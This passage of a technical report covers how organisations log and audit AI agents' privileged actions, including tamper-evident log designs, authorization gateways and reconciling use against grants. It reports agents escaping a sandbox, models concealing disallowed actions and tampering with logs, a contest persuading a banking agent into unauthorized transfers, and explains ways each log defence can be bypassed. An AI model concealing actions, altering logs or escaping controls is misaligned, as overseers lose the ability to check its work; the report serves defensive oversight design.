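The most important missing details are the action's arguments. Zhao points out that AIMS requires logs to record an action but not the values that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. An export of only the Welsh customers and an export of all 48,112 customers would produce the same AIMS entry, apart from the time and the correlation identifier. A reviewer could confirm that the agent was allowed to export from this table, but not that it was allowed to export as much as it did. In its list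 of the ten main risks for agent applications, the security organisation OWASP does ask for arguments to be logged.

The AIMS list makes more sense as a specification for a different log. Under Section 11, logs should cover authorization decisions and what followed from them, and the risk state and revocation fields belong there. A decision to allow an export does not show that the export happened, since the query may have failed. The outcome field records whether the export succeeded, and the row count shows when a filter that looks narrow matched almost everything.

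AIMS allows an organisation to record more than the minimum. The draft leaves the format of the record to each implementation, and a separate IETF proposal defines one, called a Permit.

### Passing an identifier from log to log

A correlation identifier links one action's entries across different logs. The harness or the gateway creates it when the action begins. Each system that handles the request copies the identifier into its own log and attaches it to any request it makes next. In the export, a reviewer could search for `c-8841` and find both the gateway's entry and the database's.

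Web services commonly use a header called `traceparent` for this. It contains a version number, an identifier for the whole operation, an identifier for the step that made the request, and a flag showing whether the caller is recording the trace. Google Cloud's *Investigate MCP calls using Trace* shows how to put the same value in an MCP tool call, in a field named `_meta` beside the tool's arguments. Engineers built tracing mainly to find slow or broken services, and many systems keep only a sample of traces to save money. Use records have to cover every privileged action, so an organisation should write them separately from traces, even if both share an identifier.

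The link breaks wherever one system fails to pass the identifier on. *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, gives the example of one agent leaving work for another in a message queue. No web request carries the identifier in its header, so the second agent starts a new trace, and one operation appears as two unrelated ones. To prevent this, the developer has to copy the identifier into the message.

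At Zhao's invented firm, the agent's entry for an email called tx-31 has neither a grant number nor a correlation identifier, and the firm lost an hour of the authorization server's log in a storage migration. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether the email had a grant. Calling it a violation would be a mistake, because a grant may have existed even though the records don't show one. If the firm had kept the server's log, a reviewer could have tried to match the email to an entry there by recipient, attachment and time. Such matching becomes unreliable when an agent sends many similar emails within a few minutes.

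A correlation identifier also proves little by itself, because the harness can attach any value. An agent could label an ungranted export with the identifier of an approved one. Reviewers should use the identifier to find the entries and then compare the arguments and times. A transaction token partly solves this problem, and a July version of IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) recommends using one for requests that pass through several internal services. The issuer puts a unique transaction identifier and details such as the amount in the token, and the services cannot use the token for another transaction or with altered details.

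A reviewer can also use the access token to trace a query to its grant, even if the correlation identifier has been lost. This works if the authorization server stores each token's identifier with the grant and the database logs the identifier of the token it received. As the IETF draft advises, the log should hold the token's identifier or a hash of it rather than the token itself, because an agent that can read the log could use any working tokens in it.

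### Accounts that agents and people share

In the second version of the export, the database attributes the query to `reporting`, an account that three analysts also use, so the entry is accurate but doesn't show who ran the query. Zhao constructs a similar case, in which the mail gateway logged four external emails from the agent's account and the agent's log recorded three. The gateway's log doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth by a route its own log didn't cover, the agent's log lost the entry, or a person used the account.

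Borrowed tokens, like shared passwords, make it hard to tell from a log who acted. Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who made a request, the agent that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. When they are, a log with a single "user" field cannot record them all.

An investigator may be able to work out the answer from other details, such as the network address, the name of the client program or the operating system's record of who started it. These details are unreliable, especially if the agent runs on the analyst's own laptop. Fixing the fault beforehand takes much less work. Each agent should have an account that no person uses, and if it acts for someone, its token should name both the agent and that person. Zhao would also have the mail gateway record which client sent each message. Where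 an old system allows only one account, the organisation should put that account's password in a gateway that identifies each caller before connecting, then change the password so that earlier copies stop working.

### Whether a strict gateway makes detection unnecessary

If every action passed through a gateway that applied Silverlock's stricter check, which refuses any action no grant covers, there would be no ungranted use to detect. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) argues for such refusals, which it calls pre-action authorization, and presents a system called the Open Agent Passport.

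The passport is a signed list of what an agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment and permitted recipients. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness pauses and sends the call to a policy engine. The engine checks that the passport is active and lists the requested capability, finds the policy for that capability, and tests the arguments against the limits. It refuses the call if any check fails or the policy is missing. No language model takes part in the decision, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get a payment approved. Each decision also produces a signed record.

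The delay is small, with a median of 53 milliseconds per decision across 1,000 requests to the cloud version, excluding network time from the client. Uchibeke also ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, while under a strict policy none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the engine still blocked it.

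This is an advantage over detection, which finds a bad transfer after the money has gone. But the comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the strict agent's passport listed no capabilities and had a payment limit of zero, so the engine only had to refuse everything. A working bank would need it to separate approved transfers from unapproved ones, which is harder. Participants also chose which version to attack, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system, and discloses this.

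Like Silverlock's check, a gateway controls only what passes through it. Uchibeke acknowledges that the system covers only actions that go through the tool interface and that anyone who controls the harness can bypass the check entirely. Even when an agent runs a script through the gateway, the script can open its own connections outside it, and the gateway will have logged only the command that started the script.

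Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI agents found such a path in July, during an evaluation in which they were supposed to have no direct internet access. They reached the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal service for distributing software packages, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That traffic would not have passed through a gateway on the agents' official tools.

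A gateway's policy may also be wider than the grants behind it, as in the export, where the policy allowed any table and the grant allowed one region. The gateway's log then contains a signed approval for an action that no grant covers. Log entries can also be missing. Uchibeke's system writes the entry after returning the decision to the harness, which keeps the delay short, but a crash before the entry is written could leave an allowed action unrecorded.

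An organisation that can afford a gateway should still have one, because it prevents most of the ordinary cases and makes detection easier. Its refusals are a useful list of what agents tried to do. Where every approved query has to pass through the gateway, a query in the database's log with no gateway entry suggests that something bypassed the gateway or that the gateway lost a record, and either is worth investigating.

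### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, an amending regulation of July 2026 applies this requirement from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. Whether the requirement covers an agent depends on what the agent is for, so it probably covers one that screens job applicants but not the sales agent above.

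The Article does not specify particular records for agents. Its only list of minimum contents applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. It also does not require anything other than the system itself to write the records, so a company might comply by keeping only a harness log and still be unable to tell whether a given export had a grant. Standards may eventually supply the detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Until they are in force, an organisation must decide for itself which records it needs.

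### Keeping less

Recording everything would expose private information, although it would be the easiest way to avoid missing a field. If the log stores the result of the export, security staff, contractors and perhaps other agents can read 48,112 customers' details. Full prompts may include medical or financial information, and entries that name the user let an employer see what each person was working on and when.

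Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the export, those fields are the table, the filter and the row count, but not the rows themselves. For an email, they are the recipient and the attachment's hash, but not the text. Infosecurity Magazine adds that an agent which only summarises public documents needs far less logging than one that can move money or change records.

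Some of the remaining fields don't have to be stored in readable form. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which are values computed from the identifier and a secret key, and keeping any full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. Without the key, anyone who can read the log could hash a known email address and search for the result. Recipients could be hashed too, if the grant log uses the same key and the addresses are written in the same format. Hashing wouldn't work for checking a payment against a limit, because hashes don't preserve which of two amounts is larger. Amounts, dates and filters have to remain readable to whatever does the matching.

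An investigator will sometimes need more than the matching fields, such as the text of an email or the prompt that led to an export. An organisation can keep that material in the restricted store, log everyone who opens it and delete it sooner than the use records. How long it keeps the material depends on how late an investigation might begin. Twelve weeks passed between the agent's access to the Australian portal and the notice to Services Australia, so if the store had kept full text for only thirty days, the text from June would have been deleted by then.

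## Protecting logs from agents that can alter them

A log kept outside the harness is useful only as long as nobody rewrites it, and some models have tried to hide what they did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. It reports no clear case in the final version. OpenAI's August 2026 account of the Hugging Face incident reports that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, though none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

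Both companies could report only the attempts that somebody noticed. Even a rate of 0.001% would mean one concealment in every 100,000 interactions, and a company that runs many agents can quickly reach that many interactions.

### Four faults in a log

Suppose a reviewer compares the sales agent's export of all 48,112 customers with its grant, which covered only Wales. Four faults in the logs could lead to the wrong answer:

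- Someone changes an entry. The row count in the database's log becomes 2,310, which would be plausible for Wales.
- Someone deletes an entry, and the export disappears from the log.
- Someone invents an entry, such as a grant to export the whole table.
- A system never writes the entry, as happened with the copied file in the cloud log.

Deleting a use record or inventing a grant would hide an ungranted export. A missing grant record makes an approved action look ungranted.

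A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the logger wrote them, and it is complete if the logger recorded every event of the relevant kind. Cryptography can do a lot to protect integrity but little to ensure completeness, because a hash can only cover an entry that exists. Integrity checks can detect a false entry that someone inserts into an old log, but not one that the logger itself wrote, because that entry hasn't changed since it was written.

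Log entries can go missing even without an attacker. Jing tested the approval gate's own log and found that records were silently lost when several programs wrote to it at the same moment. With two programs writing, 9.66% of records were lost, and with eight, 31.32%. Some lines were incomplete, and the software that read the log skipped them without warning unless it had been set to count them. Having a single program queue entries and write them one at a time avoids this loss. If each system also numbers its entries before sending them, the log store can detect missing entries from gaps in the numbers, but it cannot detect events that the system never logged.

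### Five defences and the faults they address

The usual defences build on one another, and none of them helps with an entry that nobody wrote.

| Defence | Changed entry | Deleted entry | Invented entry | Entry never written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-only access: the writer can add entries but cannot edit or delete them | Prevents it for that writer | Prevents it for that writer | No help | No help |
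| Hash chain: each entry's hash also covers everything before it | Detects it, unless the culprit recomputes the rest of the chain | Detects it under the same condition, except at the end of the log | Detects one slipped in among older entries, under the same condition | No help |
| Keyed chain: computing a hash requires a secret key | Detects it, unless the culprit has the key | Detects it under the same condition, except at the end of the log | Detects one from a writer without the key | No help |
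| Merkle tree: a single hash covers a whole batch | Detects it, if the culprit cannot replace that hash | Detects it under the same condition | Detects one added to a closed batch, under the same condition | No help |
| Checkpoint: another party holds the log's latest hash and length | Detects it in entries older than the checkpoint | Detects it in entries older than the checkpoint | Detects one backdated to before the checkpoint | No help |

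Write-only access is the easiest of these protections to set up. The database gets a credential that only lets it add entries to a separate log store, so an agent that takes over the database's account cannot erase what the store has already received. The agent can still send false entries or stop sending any. Jing places the gate's log where the agent has no permission to write at all, and keeps fingerprints of the gate's code and policy there too, so a reviewer can tell whether someone has altered either.

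However, the store always has administrators with wider rights. Removing an entry with one of their credentials leaves a log that looks normal, and the other defences are meant to reveal such removals.

### How a hash chain works, and two ways around it

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry, computed by a function `H`, covers both the entry's own text, `r_i`, and the hash of the entry before it:

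```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

The two bars mean the program joins the pieces before hashing them. Suppose the log store receives three entries about the export. The hashes below are made up and much shorter than real ones.

```
h_0 = 0000

r_1 = "14:02:07  token t-3097 issued to sales-agent"
h_1 = H(0000 || r_1) = 5b1e

r_2 = "14:02:10  sales-agent exported customers, 48112 rows"
h_2 = H(5b1e || r_2) = c09a

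r_3 = "14:02:50  sales-agent made the folder public"
h_3 = H(c09a || r_3) = 72f4
```

If someone changes 48112 to 2310, a verifier who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets a different value, say 18d3, instead of the logged c09a. If c09a is also replaced with 18d3, the verifier finds a mismatch at entry 3, because hashing 18d3 with entry 3 does not give 72f4. The verifier can also detect the deletion of entry 2, because hashing 5b1e with entry 3 does not give 72f4 either.

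Deleting entry 3 would go undetected, because the two remaining entries still give 5b1e and c09a, and neither hash depends on anything that came later. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a screening system for AI-planned genome edits whose audit log uses such a chain, and states the general rule that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A verifier therefore cannot tell a shortened log from one that was always that short. This matters because an agent that has just done something it shouldn't would want to remove the most recent entries.

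Someone who controls the whole log can also rebuild it. After changing the row count, they compute a new hash for entry 2, use it to compute a new hash for entry 3, and continue to the end. This needs no secret, because anyone can run the hash function, and the altered log forms a valid chain. Ali and colleagues say their own release has this weakness, since the same administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. The chain still detects accidents and tampering by people with fewer rights, but the administrator can rewrite the log unnoticed.

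### Adding a key

A keyed hash chain stops someone who can write to the store but lacks the key from rebuilding the hashes. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, uses one to store signed human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. The program gives each entry an HMAC, a keyed hash of that entry and the previous entry's HMAC. An agent without the key could still change the row count, but it could not compute the HMACs needed to hide the change.

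Deleting the last entry, entry 3, does not break this HMAC chain, and an agent can do it without the key because no new HMAC is needed. Fernandez overlooks this case in writing that any deletion breaks the chain.

The logging program also needs access to the HMAC key. If the key is on the machine where the agent works, an agent with administrator rights may be able to read it, alter the log and recompute every HMAC. A logger can limit the damage by replacing its key after every entry with a hash of the old key, then erasing the old one. Because the hash can't feasibly be reversed, an agent that takes the current key can forge later entries but can't recompute the HMACs of earlier ones. A trusted party that kept the first key can derive all the others and check the log.

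Once an intruder fully controls the machine that writes a log, good design can still protect the entries made before the break-in, but it cannot guarantee that later entries are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) takes this limit from Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

### Merkle trees and checkpoints

To check one old entry against the end of a chain, a verifier needs every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree removes this need. The logger hashes each entry in a batch, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries:

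```
root = H( H( H(r_1) || H(r_2) )  ||  H( H(r_3) || H(r_4) ) )
```

Showing that the export is in this batch requires only the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. For a batch of 100 entries, seven hashes are enough. Crosby and Wallach designed efficient structures of this kind for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For agent logs, the main benefit is privacy, since an outside auditor can confirm that one export is in the log without reading what other employees' agents did that day. But an intruder who can replace the root can rebuild the tree as easily as the chain.

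Detecting a shortened or rebuilt log requires someone beyond the intruder's reach to hold a record of its earlier state. This record can be a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of the log's state. In the example, the checkpoint consists of the hash 72f4 and the number of entries, three. If someone cuts off the last entry, the verifier counts only two. If someone rebuilds the chain, it no longer ends in 72f4. The party holding the checkpoint learns nothing about customers or exports, so an organisation can give it to an outsider with little risk.

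A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the store sends one after every 100 entries and 60 more have arrived since the last one, an intruder can still remove or rewrite those 60. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that whoever runs the log may delay sending checkpoints, so somebody has to notice when one fails to arrive. A checkpoint also cannot restore entries, so if no copy exists elsewhere, it can prove only that the log was once longer or different.

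Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to keep checkpoints. They think a hash chain on storage that cannot be rewritten is enough for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor may do well with a timestamping service or a transparency log, which is a public log that accepts additions but no changes. They think a public blockchain makes sense only if the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. They estimate that recording a checkpoint every 100 events, over 100,000 events, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. For an organisation that watches its own agents, a separate account with different administrators is probably enough.

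### Testing each layer: Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder prototype combines these layers. It records each tool call as a structured entry, chains the entries, closes a Merkle tree after every 100 entries, and publishes a checkpoint on a blockchain. Each checkpoint also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and attacked it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. They tried editing an event, deleting one, reordering events, and forking the log. A fork is a second version that shares its beginning with the original and then differs, which would let an operator show different histories to different auditors. The researchers repeated the attacks, adding one more layer each time.

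| Layers in place | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain and Merkle tree | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain, Merkle tree and checkpoint | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed both the edit and the deletion of the last event because each entry stores the hash of the one before it, so no entry stores the hash of the last. The Merkle tree detected both changes because the recorder had already saved a hash of the last event when it closed the batch. An intruder who could also replace those saved hashes could hide the changes, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a cut-off end after a break-in requires copies on another machine. A forked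 log is internally consistent, so the verifier could recognise one only by comparing it with the published checkpoints.

No layer raised a false alarm. Ten positions in one artificial log are too few to estimate how often real tampering would succeed, but these outcomes follow from the mathematics, and the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The protection also adds little overhead. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and an entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272.

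Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that they don't aim for a complete record, because their recorder sits at a gateway and misses any action that bypasses it. As future work, they suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that an outsider could check that nobody had disabled the recording. This would guard against a dishonest operator, but it wouldn't help with the agent that found a database password and never used the gateway.

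### When the record is false from the start

Hash chains, trees and checkpoints all protect an entry after the logger has written it. In *Hearsay*, the experiment that Zhao cites, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness itself writes a false record. They added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and modified aider to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because the harness had computed correct hashes of the false text.

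Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding agents and including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three keep a log that accepts only additions, but the framework itself writes it. The other thirteen have no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant file and line each time. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. People checked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample did not include this property. The audit also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. It suggests that an organisation that wants an independently checkable record will have to add its own outside log, which it can do with any of these frameworks.

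SWE-agent's records can lose information without any tampering. The framework accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in a single reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for one call, and saves a record containing neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it dropped replies for this reason or because a call had an argument it did not accept. The rejected calls never ran, so the records were missing attempts, not completed actions. A reviewer would still want to see those attempts, since a rejected call to read payroll data is a reason to check what the agent did next. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent rather than the other harnesses.

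### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a falsified record can be spotted by reading it closely, using 115 records of coding tasks. They copied each record and removed, rewrote or invented one item in the copy, such as reporting a failed test as passed. Three models read the originals and the copies in separate sessions and judged whether each had been altered. Twenty people also read them, with three judging each copy and the majority deciding.

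| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the altered records but also called many clean records altered. Claude was best at telling the two groups apart, yet it still missed half of the alterations. Dai and colleagues made the changes subtle on purpose. Before using them, they required that a strong model, shown an original and its altered copy side by side, do no better than chance at picking out the altered one. Meeting that requirement took five revisions of their method. Models would presumably do better at detecting clumsy tampering.

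Missing entries were particularly hard for the models to notice. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 records containing an invented sentence, while DeepSeek flagged 11 of them, the same number as among the honest records. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence every time as the agent's own report. An organisation that uses a model to summarise agent logs should therefore not expect the model to mention in its summary that a log looks wrong.

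### Comparing the record with a second log

Dai and colleagues got much better results from a second log, which they call the ledger. They ran each harness in a sandbox where all traffic with the model passed through a proxy that logged every request and reply. The sandbox also logged each program that started and each file that changed. A short program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite.

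For the main test, Dai and colleagues set the comparison rules before the records existed. They then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5 and altered 66 of the resulting records. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of these, but only for tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

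The comparison did less well in an earlier test on runs with DeepSeek. It caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The exceptions cover text that a harness legitimately handles by itself, such as a final tool result that it never sends back to the model. After Dai and colleagues extended the list of exceptions, the comparison flagged only one clean record. They already knew how these harnesses behaved by the time of the main test, so an organisation that sets up such a comparison for a new harness can expect false alarms at first.

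They also tested their own method by having a model with access to the comparison rules and the ledger write 100 false entries designed to pass. The comparison caught all 65 that contained new text but accepted all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter rule, under which each ledger entry can account for only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that the original rule had passed.

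In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it, and wrote the same false result in its own record. The logged model traffic therefore contained the false result too. The sandbox's log of programs still showed that the test had failed, and it exposed all 11 falsifications with no false alarms on 14 runs without falsification. This supports taking records of permission use from the system where an action takes effect, because a log of what the model received can contain the same false information as the harness's record.

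Dai and colleagues tested the method on only five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, and stopped every run after seven minutes. They assumed that the harness could neither write to the ledger nor reach the model except through the proxy, and in the main test they enforced this with separate database accounts and a closed network. They also assumed that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. If that is untrue, the model provider's own copies offer some protection, and in the main test all 708 of them matched the ledger exactly. At the end of a run, the last tool result never goes back to the model, so the ledger shows only whether the program reported success. The comparison missed one rewrite for this reason.

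None of these tests involved grants or covered actions in remote systems, such as a company's customer database. For those actions, the database's own log would have to serve as the second record. Comparing records should still work, because a missing log entry can be detected only by finding the event in another record. The comparison will miss any event that neither system recorded.

### A rule for placing logs

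For each log, an organisation should list the credentials that can be used to change it, delete entries or switch it off, and check whether the agent could obtain any of them. The agent might find or inherit a credential, or it might change a script that another program runs with administrator rights. This last route is easy to miss when a coding agent maintains those scripts.

For the sales agent, the answers might look like this:

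| Log | Credentials that could alter or stop it | How the agent might obtain one | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database log, stored on the database server | Database administrator's password | Reading a configuration file that contains it | Send each entry at once to a store where that password does not work |
| Cloud control log | Cloud administrator's role | Running in an administrator's session | Give the agent its own role, and keep the log in a separate cloud account |
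| Grant log | Authorization server's administrator account | Editing the scripts that install updates on that server | Require a person outside the agent's team to approve changes to those scripts |
| Checkpoints | The account of the auditor who holds them | Resetting its password through the company's sign-in service | Use an account that the company's sign-in service does not control |

The same questions apply to any key that protects a chain and to the program that verifies the chain. An agent that can edit the verifier could make it report success every time, even if the agent cannot alter the log. The answers also change whenever someone gives the agent a new tool or role, so the list needs to be reviewed each time.

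Sometimes there is no practical way to stop an agent from altering a log. A reviewer can still use the log, but should give more weight to entries that count against the agent than to entries that clear it. An agent trying to hide an export has no reason to invent a record of one. But if the record of an export is missing, or a grant that would authorize the export appears in no other system, the agent might have deleted the record or forged the grant.

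## Matching recorded use against recorded grants

Reconciliation compares the use log with the grant log to find uses that no grant covers. A program can do most of this work because both logs have structured entries. But people first have to decide what counts as a match and what to conclude when a log has a gap.

### When a grant covers a use

A grant covers a use if all of these conditions hold:

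- the agent that acted is the one the grant names;
- the grant allows the action on that resource;
- the arguments fall within the grant's scope;
- someone approved the grant before the action;
- the action took place after the grant's start and before its expiry or revocation, whichever came first.

Suppose the table `uses` has a row for each privileged action and the table `grants` has a row for each approved grant. This query returns the uses that no grant covers:

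```sql
SELECT u.use_id
FROM uses u
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM grants g
  WHERE g.agent = u.agent
    AND g.action = u.action
    AND g.resource = u.resource
    AND args_within(u.args, g.args)
    AND g.approved_at <= u.time
    AND g.starts_at <= u.time
    AND u.time < LEAST(g.expires_at,
                       COALESCE(g.revoked_at, g.expires_at))
);
```

The last condition uses the earlier of the expiry and revocation times, or the expiry time if nobody revoked the grant. The organisation has to write the function `args_within` for each kind of action. For the sales agent's export, it would return false because the grant covered customers in Wales and the query had no filter.

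The same arguments can appear in different forms, such as an amount in pounds in one log and in pence in the other, so the program has to convert them to a standard form before comparing them. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested such a conversion on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. The conversion reduced the share of equivalent pairs that were missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, and no pair with different effects was treated as equivalent. When recorded use is matched against grants, missing an equivalence causes a false alarm, while confusing two different actions could hide an ungranted use.

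Missing fields need a separate check before the query runs. If a use record has no recipient, SQL can't evaluate the comparison as true, so the query returns the use as though no grant covered it, even though the record is too incomplete to tell. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can decide from those records whether an action complied, however many other events they contain.

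### Counting how often an agent used an approval

The query also doesn't check how many uses a grant allows. If Alvarez approved one email and the agent sent it twice, both emails would match the grant. The program therefore has to sort each grant's uses by time and treat any beyond the permitted number as unmatched.

Counting uses per token can miss an agent acting twice on one approval. Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent with approval for one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds but the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent asks again and the issuer gives it a new single-use token. The agent then pays twice, even though it uses each token only once. In 10,152 test runs where the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain, agents from three model families proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement was lost.

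The grant log needs an identifier for each approval that stays the same if the server issues another token or creates another grant entry for that approval. The program should count completed actions rather than requests, because a well-designed payment service recognises a retry and returns the earlier result. Two requests then produce one payment, and the agent has done nothing wrong.

### Where the grants come from

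The `grants` table has to come from the authorization server because an agent's own memory of its permissions is unreliable. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment in which lines from an agent's action log were written back into its memory over three rounds. The program that maintained the memory created 171 permission records supported only by the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a control run. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but a reviewer who used this memory as the grant log would find permissions that nobody had granted.

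A rule that requires approval is of little use on logs that don't record approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, presents five rules written in a formal language for events over time. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action, such as deletions or payments. On recorded runs of GPT-4o from the AgentDojo benchmark, the rules together flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 runs with no attack. None of the recorded runs contained an approval, so the rules flagged every risky action, whether or not it was legitimate. On banking tasks, where ordinary work involves payments, they flagged 79.2% of the runs with no attack.

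Shah and Kathrotia got a similar result with a common tracing format. It keeps no lasting record of approvals, which led to false alarms on 35% of benign runs. Neither test gave the covering rule any grants to match, so these figures aren't evidence against the rule, but they suggest that an organisation should build the grant log before the query.

### Matching by identifier, then by scope

The query above searches every grant for each use. It is more reliable to begin with the grant that the agent's token belongs to. A program can reconcile the logs in this order:

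1. Look up each use's token identifier in the authorization server's log, find the grant behind it, and test all the conditions against that grant.
2. If the use has no identifier, or its grant fails a condition, search the agent's other grants for one that covers it.
3. List every use that still has no covering grant.

An identifier only lets the program find the grant. The program must still check that the use falls within the grant's scope and times, because even an expired grant has a genuine identifier. The program should also take the identifier from the database's or mail gateway's log, not from the harness's log.

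Searching by scope is useful when an old system doesn't log token identifiers, but it can find a covering grant by coincidence. Suppose the sales agent finds a password in a file and uses it to read the `orders` table. If it also has a grant to read that table for another task, the search will match the read to that grant and hide that the agent used a credential nobody had given it. The more grants an agent has, and the broader they are, the more often this will happen.

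The program also has to remember which grants it has already matched. Suppose an agent has two grants for one payment each. One allows it to pay either invoice 17 or invoice 18, and the other only invoice 17. The agent pays both invoices, which the grants allow. If the program matches invoice 17 to the broader grant, the remaining grant doesn't cover invoice 18, and that payment appears to have no grant. To avoid this, the program should look for the pairing that leaves the fewest uses unmatched, known as a maximum bipartite matching.

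A match by scope is weaker evidence, so the organisation should count these matches separately and have a person check a sample. It should reject a match if any other detail contradicts it, such as a different user, task reference or correlation identifier.

### Clocks that disagree

For the approved email in Zhao's example, the authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14 and the mail gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock had been five seconds slow, it would have logged the delivery at 10:02:10, and the email would appear to have gone out a second before anyone approved it.

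Keeping all the clocks synchronised makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Let *d* be the largest difference the organisation expects between two clocks, *s* the start of the grant, *e* its end and *t* the recorded time of the use. Then:

- if *s* + *d* ≤ *t* < *e* − *d*, the use fell within the grant's period;
- if *t* < *s* − *d* or *t* ≥ *e* + *d*, it fell outside;
- otherwise the times alone can't settle it.

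The order of events may settle doubtful cases near the start of a grant. If the server issues a token only after approval, any action that used the token must have come after the approval, even if the gateway's clock showed an earlier time. No similar evidence exists for the end of a grant, because a token can keep working after its grant expires. The organisation could avoid some disputes by deciding in advance which moment counts as the time of an action. This might be when the database accepts the query for a long export, or when the gateway accepts an email, since delivery can take much longer if the recipient's server is down.

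Small timing differences matter less for grants that last hours or days. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule under which consent to an export lasts 24 hours, using logs they wrote themselves. Their checker accepted an export 12 hours after consent, flagged the same export after 48 hours, and accepted it when the user had renewed consent 10 hours before the export.

### Batches and delegated work

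If one grant lists forty documents for one recipient, the program should split it into forty rows, each with its own hash and number of permitted uses. Otherwise an agent could send one document forty times and stay within the total. One record of use may contain several actions, such as a call that deletes 200 files, and the grant has to cover all of them. If a grant sets a total limit, the program has to add the uses up. Six £1,000 payments would each fit a £5,000 limit if checked separately, but they total £6,000.

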